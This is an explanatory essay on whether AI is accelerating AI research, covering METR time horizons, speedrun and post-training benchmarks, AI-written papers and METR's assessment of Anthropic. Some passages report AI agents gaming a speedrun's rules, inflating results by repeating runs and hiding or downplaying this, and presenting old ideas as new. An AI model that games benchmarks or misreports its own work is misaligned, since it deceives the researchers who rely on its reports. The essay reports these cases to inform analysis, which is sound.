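Post-training also takes time. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI couldn't simply do the same with its larger GPT-4.5, because post-training requires many experiments and a lot of high-quality data. The experiments are slower and more expensive on large models, and the data takes time to design and collect. Much of it comes from human experts or from software that people wrote. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that once AI surpasses people, it will have to produce better data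 than any that exists, which would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI's competitors made significant gains from larger main training runs during the same period.

The proof that a fixed delay rules out infinite growth applies only if every improvement goes through the delay, so it doesn't cover a company that can also use faster shortcuts, such as better tools or cheaper ways to run the models it already has. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a company can improve its AI through these shortcuts before it needs a new base model, which Chan and colleagues say is unclear.

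### What delay does to the trigger

The length of a round doesn't change the value of *r* at which progress starts to accelerate, but it affects how soon anyone would notice. If each improvement leads to 1.01 others, the number of improvements per round doubles after about 70 rounds. That would take more than 17 years if each round lasted three months, but ten weeks if each lasted a day. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model with delayed feedback, in which fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a system has crossed the threshold.

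Growth rates alone wouldn't show whether AI ability was approaching a vertical asymptote. If a measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many economic models would suggest that it was, but growth rates that rise steadily like this never produce an asymptote. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times (how long each round of improvement takes), particularly for main training runs and post-training, because shrinking generation times would be more informative than rising growth rates.

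The delays make it hard to believe that matching human researchers would lead to vastly superhuman AI within days. The first system to match them could start improving tools and experiments immediately, but any successor that needed a new base model would take at least one more training run, which currently means months. Reaching vastly superhuman AI within weeks would require companies to have already made their training runs drastically shorter, or post-training to improve models much more than anyone has shown it can.

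Slow feedback from one generation of models to the next is a much weaker objection to a sudden jump in the pace of research. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a decade of progress would still take only a year. Human-level ability could therefore trigger a sudden speed-up in research even if the feedback took a year or more to show.

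## How AI systems compare with human researchers today

How close AI is to causing such a speed-up depends on how much of a researcher's work it can already do. The best models now often beat skilled people at tasks where a computer can score each attempt automatically. Models have done much worse when an expert has to judge the finished research, even on projects where they did all the programming without help.

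### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements. METR gives AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time that skilled people need for each task as a measure of its difficulty. It then fits a curve to each system's results, which in simplified form is

*p* = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*]

Here *p* is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is 0.5.

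A system with a 12-hour horizon would complete only half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. If *b* were 0.6, it would complete 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. It would have at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 70 minutes or less.

In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra predicted that month that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do nearly all the tasks in the test, and METR had only rough estimates of how long people would take on many of the longest ones.

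Later models are too capable for the test to measure well. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The same month, METR's estimate of the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the results.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, and time horizons on the original tasks had doubled about every four months.

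The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. One possible bias remains untested. If more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which could also distort the trend.

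A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. It found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons grew faster than their abilities while they were in the 2-to-30-minute range.

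Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028. Such forecasts assume that long projects differ from short tasks only in length. METR pointed out in January 2026 that its tasks were all self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. None of the tasks involved interacting with a person, so even a three-year horizon wouldn't show that a model could replace someone on a three-year project. The original time horizons are therefore most relevant to definitions of human level based on coding, but they don't measure speed or price, which are also conditions for a superhuman coder.

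### Making training faster

Some tests come closer to AI research by giving an agent a working training program and asking it to speed it up without making the trained model worse. On METR's RE-Bench, an early set of seven research-engineering problems from 2024, agents outscored human experts when both had two hours, but the experts outscored the best agents when both had eight. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, though most of these solutions were no better than the starting code.

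AI systems now outperform skilled people given eight hours on some AI research problems. In Anthropic's speed-up test, the company's best model did far better than a skilled person does in that time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several other experiments in which agents beat human experts, including one by the company Prime Intellect on training models of GPT-2's size.

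Several of these experiments use the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts by 18 models on a version that focuses on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's numbers during training. Each attempt had eight Nvidia H200 chips and lasted up to eight days. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol only one chip for less than a day, and Anthropic's test uses ordinary processors.

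Build Fast with AI (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of a performance gap and Claude Opus 5 closed 52–54%. Running each model several times matters because one lucky attempt can make a weak model look strong.

Prime Intellect isn't confident that methods discovered in a speedrun would work at larger scale or that anyone would use them to train a real model. The most important past advances helped large models far more than small ones, so an agent that excels at the speedrun may be finding less valuable improvements.

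AI agents can also get fast times by taking shortcuts. In the CIFAR speedrun, contestants train an image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result so far ("state of the art", or SOTA), but also that it gamed the rules. Someone therefore has to check how an agent reached its score before counting the result as research progress.

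Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR tested it on several tasks, including the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, METR's own version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The result was a main reason METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain. It based these judgements partly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

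A speedrun gives the agent a goal, a way to measure success and code to start from. Strong results are therefore good evidence that AI can do well-specified research work, which is roughly what OpenAI means by a research intern. They provide little evidence of whether AI could have chosen a goal worth pursuing.

### AI that trains other AI

PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed amount of time to post-train small language models to do better on question-answering tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months. Kirgis and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 kept stopping before its time ran out, so the testers had to tell it to continue.

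OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train its smaller commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna. The Decoder reports that Sol did this autonomously, from a "fairly underspecified prompt". OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks.

Sol's work on Luna comes closer than the other tests to the definition in which an AI system builds its own successor, but Luna isn't Sol's successor. On OpenAI's benchmark for recursive self-improvement, Sol scored 16.2 points above GPT-5.5. Luna scored below Sol, so Sol helped to make a system that was worse than itself at AI research. Sol's work was also limited to post-training, which is only one stage of development. OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached its High threshold for self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document doesn't mention Sol's work on Luna.

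Chan and colleagues count the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher project of April 2026 among the cases in which AI has beaten human experts. Several AI agents worked in parallel, looking for ways to improve the performance of a strong model trained under the supervision of a weaker one. AI safety researchers study this setup because people may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are.

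Discovering a better training method is closer to real research than speeding up a program is. But the agents could measure the trained model's performance automatically and quickly tell whether an idea had worked. Kirgis and colleagues also describe the human comparison as "bounded", so it doesn't show what experts could have achieved with unlimited time.

### Research judgement

Some evidence suggests that AI already has some research taste. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. They also cite a comparison by Anthropic in which AI sometimes chose the next research step better than people did. These results are relevant to the definitions that require good judgement as well as coding skill.

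However, judging a single idea or decision is easier than directing a project. A researcher also has to think of the options, notice when a decision is needed, and deal with the consequences of earlier choices. An AI system could be better than people at picking the more promising of two experiments and still spend a week on a question that neither would answer.

In its November tests, METR gave models some of this more open-ended work, asking them to design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had seen a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5, which made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task. In June, METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate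 leading AI research projects that last several weeks.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round, including the two newer ones in the title, met the employee standard. Epoch AI studies AI development but doesn't train leading models, and its tasks also include graphic design, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether AI could replace an AI company's researchers. They do suggest that today's models fall short of Eth and Davidson's ASARA definition, which requires AI that can substitute for every remote research worker.

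### Papers written by AI

Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to academic conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. Sakana's system, The AI Scientist-v2, came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote up the results. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Sakana submitted three papers to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at a leading language-research conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to the reviewers.

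An acceptance shows that AI can produce a paper that some reviewers consider good enough, but peer review depends partly on chance. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS assigned some submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and the results implied that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

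Acceptance is partly a matter of chance, so a developer can improve its odds by submitting many papers. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten of them has an 89% chance of at least one success. Sakana disclosed how many papers it had submitted, but other developers may not. Reviewers also have only a few hours to decide whether a finding is correct, new and useful.

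### Rediscovering a human invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding comparison by Epoch AI. It used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique that improved on SDPO's starting point by as much as SDPO did. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a GPU (the kind of chip used for AI) and no internet access.

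On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from steps the rules didn't allow. After Owen and Bye corrected for both, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from existing methods that Sol knew about. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs. Chance makes some runs score higher than others, so the best of several runs will look good even if the method does nothing. If scores typically vary by about one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both models also presented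 old ideas as new.

Exaggerated research claims reduce the value of a large AI workforce. If a person has to check every claimed discovery, a company can use only as many discoveries as its staff can check. Feeding false results into later research would be worse, because further experiments would build on improvements that didn't exist.

Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, appeared to have memorised details of SDPO during training, but neither fully matched the original result. Astra partly rebuilt the technique and got the highest score, but didn't say where its method came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

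The test sets a high bar because it compares AI with one published success rather than with a group of researchers who had the same budget. Many competent researchers would presumably fail to match SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours, and the comparison leaves out unsuccessful projects that came before the published method. The results are therefore stronger evidence that AI falls short of very good researchers than that it falls short of average ones. Epoch AI has also run the test on only one invention so far.

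Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic's technology can do. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in leading-edge AI R&D. That doesn't explain Sol's poor result, but it is a reason to be careful about judging a company's internal systems by the models it sells.

### Two papers marked by their rivals

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model designed for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each paper's authors graded the results.

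The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and GPU time for experiments. They could search the web, start other agents to help them and send their drafts to AI reviewing tools. Their goal was a paper good enough for NeurIPS. The authors' marks were poor:

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
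| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering much better than most of the team had expected. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired a set of rented computers that kept crashing, and produced complete manuscripts. They couldn't resolve one fault in the software around them, so people had to fix it. The literature reviews also impressed both authors, who found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own.

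The agents did worse once their ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small experiments with artificial changes to the data. It then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who marked the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent may only have tried the wrong six approaches, or not tested them properly.

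The AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision. A human researcher might have started over, but the agents narrowed their claims and added qualifications. They also gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that rated their early drafts favorably.

The agents' budgets didn't limit them. One agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 budget and the other about 40%, so each cost between $1,000 and $1,300 to run, not counting the GPUs. A researcher who cost a company $500,000 a year would cost more than $8,000 for six days. The agents would easily have met a condition of equal cost if their work had been good enough.

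Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software in case the original software had caused the mistakes. Sol found a more realistic dataset but repeated most of the other mistakes. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused.

Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents didn't hide unfavourable results, and they dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because Epoch AI's models had to raise a numerical score, while these agents had to persuade a reviewer who could examine their methods.

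Two papers are a very small sample. The markers knew that AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. The original authors had also spent months on their projects and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the AI, because the worst criticisms concerned which experiments it chose, not how many it ran. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

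### When nobody can score the answer quickly

With some exceptions, these results show that models do best when they can make an attempt, get a score and try again, and worst when they have to decide what would count as a good result and whether they have reached one. Training explains much of this difference, because models learn from scored attempts and nobody has a quick, reliable way to score the choice of a research question.

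AI can still fall short of experienced researchers even on work that requires no new research idea, such as debugging. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Bugs in training programs can be hard to find because they may not produce an error message. The only sign may be a model that learns slightly less than it should, and the researcher has to work out which of many possible causes to test.

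AI systems also seem to be weak at learning from failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but their play didn't improve. In a small attempt at getting AI to improve AI, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to study the failures of their trial runs and improve the software that the agents used. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems.

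If AI models can recognise good research more reliably than they can produce it, developers might be able to train better judgement by using the models' reviews as the missing score. The AI reviews of the two rejected papers are encouraging because they raised many of the experts' criticisms. But they mixed fatal flaws with trivial ones, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing the same reviewers on both strong and weak papers would show whether they can tell the difference.

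## Whether AI progress has already sped up

AI can speed up researchers' work without matching their ability. AI companies now publish figures on how much of that work their models do, and the figures are rising quickly. Most measure activity, such as how much code the models write. This activity has sped up AI progress only if it produces more research results, and those results lead to better models sooner than people would have built them without AI.

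### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. By September the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which describes a securities filing. Anthropic also added about eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third quarter.

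The share of code written by AI is now too close to 100% to rise much further, and it could reach 100% while people still made every decision about what to build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore tracks how much of the company's R&D is led by AI. Claude led 26% of it in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

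If Claude did the 26% of the work it leads instantly, and people did the other 74% no faster than before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude mostly leads work that wasn't delaying the research.

OpenAI has figures that are a little closer to measuring research results. In August 2026, its researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. They also asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. But OpenAI had much more compute in 2026, so its researchers would probably have run more experiments even without better AI. The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up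 a growing share of its researchers' time.

At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### What eight times more code is worth

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. A common way for economists to combine two equally important kinds of work is

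research output = √(code × other work)

If the amount of code grows eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

This result depends little on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If researchers divide their time sensibly, an elasticity of substitution from 0.5 to 2 gives a factor between 2.7 and 2.9. The result changes only if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even infinitely fast coding would then free only half of a researcher's time, so code and research output could at most double. An eightfold increase in code rules out that case, as long as the extra code is useful.

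Much of the extra code may add little value. AI often uses more lines than a person would to do the same job. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. People also take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped when code is easier to produce. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them. If half of the new code is unnecessary and half of the rest hardly matters, eight times as much code is worth only twice as much, and research output grows by a factor of 1.4.

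Researchers who get more done also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important, so the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour. Models also improve because companies keep training with more compute. Cotra estimates that software progress would have to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which means that software normally provides between half and two-thirds of progress.

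The table applies these assumptions to Anthropic's code figures. Each number is a multiple of the level before AI assistance.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 | 45 |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Pace of software progress | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Overall pace of progress | 1.3 to 1.5 | 1.8 to 2.1 |

The calculation could easily be too high, because it counts every line of code as useful and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with coding. The third-quarter column is especially doubtful. Researchers' output may have more than doubled in three months, but the increase may also reflect Anthropic's agents producing far more code that makes little difference.

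### Asking the researchers

Companies can also ask their staff about uplift, the factor by which AI raises their research output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median estimate was about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that by October, staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. That figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

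People can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have become much better since then, and METR thinks they were probably saving developers time by early 2026, but it had trouble measuring how much. This was partly because people who run several agents at once can't easily say how long each task took.

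Surveys with poorly chosen questions are even less reliable. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of it.

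Even an accurate survey would measure only how much work people get done, not how fast AI improves. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait just as long for chips to run it on, and the experiment may be no more likely to succeed.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't ask to try those models.

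Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

The evidence METR could publish relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted each model's score against the date when most Anthropic employees could start using it, which let METR include models the company never released. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

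The confidence interval accounts only for errors in the models' scores. The index also requires an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, because a point on it has no fixed size. Depending on that assumption, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

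The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025. If a company normally gains 10 points a year, slows to 7 and then speeds up to 14, its pace is double that of the slow period but only 1.4 times its normal pace. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

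Public models alone don't clearly show a lasting speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says their scores could also fit a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models are hard to reconcile with that explanation because their scores continue along the steeper line. Outsiders who follow only product launches would therefore have noticed the speedup later than Anthropic's staff.

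### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026.

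Anthropic's employees disagree about the cause. One told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more experiments. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described "signs of life". If METR's estimate is right, AI accounts for a large part of a doubling in the pace of progress, even though people still direct the research. That fits Christiano's prediction that mediocre AI would speed up progress before excellent AI arrived, and counts against the idea that progress won't speed up much until AI can replace researchers.

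Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress would take far more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Software progress would have to be two to three times as fast, which would require four to nine times as much research labour if labour and compute are equally important. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the productivity gain has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the gain needed by October is about tenfold.

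Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because Cotra considers much higher and lower values plausible, and the poll could be far off.

### The evidence outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

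The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially valuable to outside researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in their model, along with how the companies divide their research spending and how many technical advances come from AI. The information on bottlenecks matters too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust.

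METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and disclosed several possible threats to its independence. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

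The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, only the private version gave the central estimate, which was just below 2, and stated that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

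The difference mattered because Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI R&D is a doubling of the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

### Expected and observed acceleration

In early November, Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

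The announcement doesn't confirm METR's finding, because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. But any disagreement about the present may be small. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3, so a true value of 1.8 would be consistent with its assessment but fall short of a doubling.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

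This is good evidence that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without any visible change in the pace of progress. AI may still have contributed, because progress might have slowed without it as ideas got harder to find. Google DeepMind may also have adopted AI agents later than Anthropic or used them for different work. The two companies use different indexes, and outsiders can't properly check either index.

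Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, sounded less cautious a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI's contribution grew over the autumn, or if it helped the company release models more often without making their abilities improve faster. An executive's description of what helped is much weaker evidence than a measured trend, so the October findings should still count for more.

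### What chips, staff and money could explain

AI companies have been buying more chips every year, including during METR's baseline period, so compute could explain the faster progress only if it had started growing more quickly. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause at Anthropic.

Other inputs could also explain some of the acceleration. Extra chips for experiments would let researchers test more ideas even if the company's largest training runs grew no faster than before. New staff and better training data bought from outside suppliers would also help. METR's estimate that 80% of the acceleration comes from AI already allows for these causes, but it can't separate them as an experiment could, because staff, chips and AI assistance all increased together.

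Commercial success can speed up all of these inputs at once. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate for part of 2026. AI also contributes to progress through this revenue, but this source of acceleration would weaken if sales growth slowed, even if the models remained just as useful to researchers.

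### Why twice as fast isn't yet self-sustaining

A self-sustaining acceleration would continue without more staff or chips. METR's estimate compares one rate before October 2025 with another afterwards. It doesn't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of 2025, or what would have happened if Anthropic had stopped hiring and buying chips.

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this question with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that the feedback sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes AI R&D at least 15% more productive. In their model, each point gained through better software makes further improvements harder to find, so researchers need to be about 15% more productive to keep up the pace.

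They then estimate the actual gain from the uplift that engineers report. Since coding agents appeared, uplift has grown to about four while the index has risen by 16 points, so the average gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 0.09, or 9%

To break even over the same 16 points, uplift would have had to reach

1.15^16 ≈ 9.4

With staff and compute held fixed, research would have become four times as productive, but keeping up the pace would have become 9.4 times as difficult, so software progress would have slowed to about 43% of its original speed. It didn't actually slow, because companies kept adding people and chips. An outside observer could therefore see progress speeding up even though the feedback from AI was too weak to sustain it alone.

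Two of the calculation's authors, writing for METR, describe it as "very loose" and a first draft. It depends on self-reported uplift, and if the true uplift were 2.8 instead of 4, the gain per point would be less than 7%. The break-even rate also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which the available data don't settle.

Cunningham and colleagues also stress that the return has been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate its current value. Anthropic's polls suggest a large recent increase. If uplift tripled from 4 in March 2026 to 12 in October, the gain per point would have been above 15% as long as the index rose by less than about eight points in those seven months. But the two polls asked different people in different ways, and Anthropic's models were improving quickly, so they may well have gained more than eight points.

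Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment that each additional point on the index has recently raised uplift by a larger factor than the point before. If that continues, the return could pass the break-even rate while people still lead most of the research. Anthropic could test this by reporting each model's index score and a controlled measurement of how much that model speeds up its researchers.
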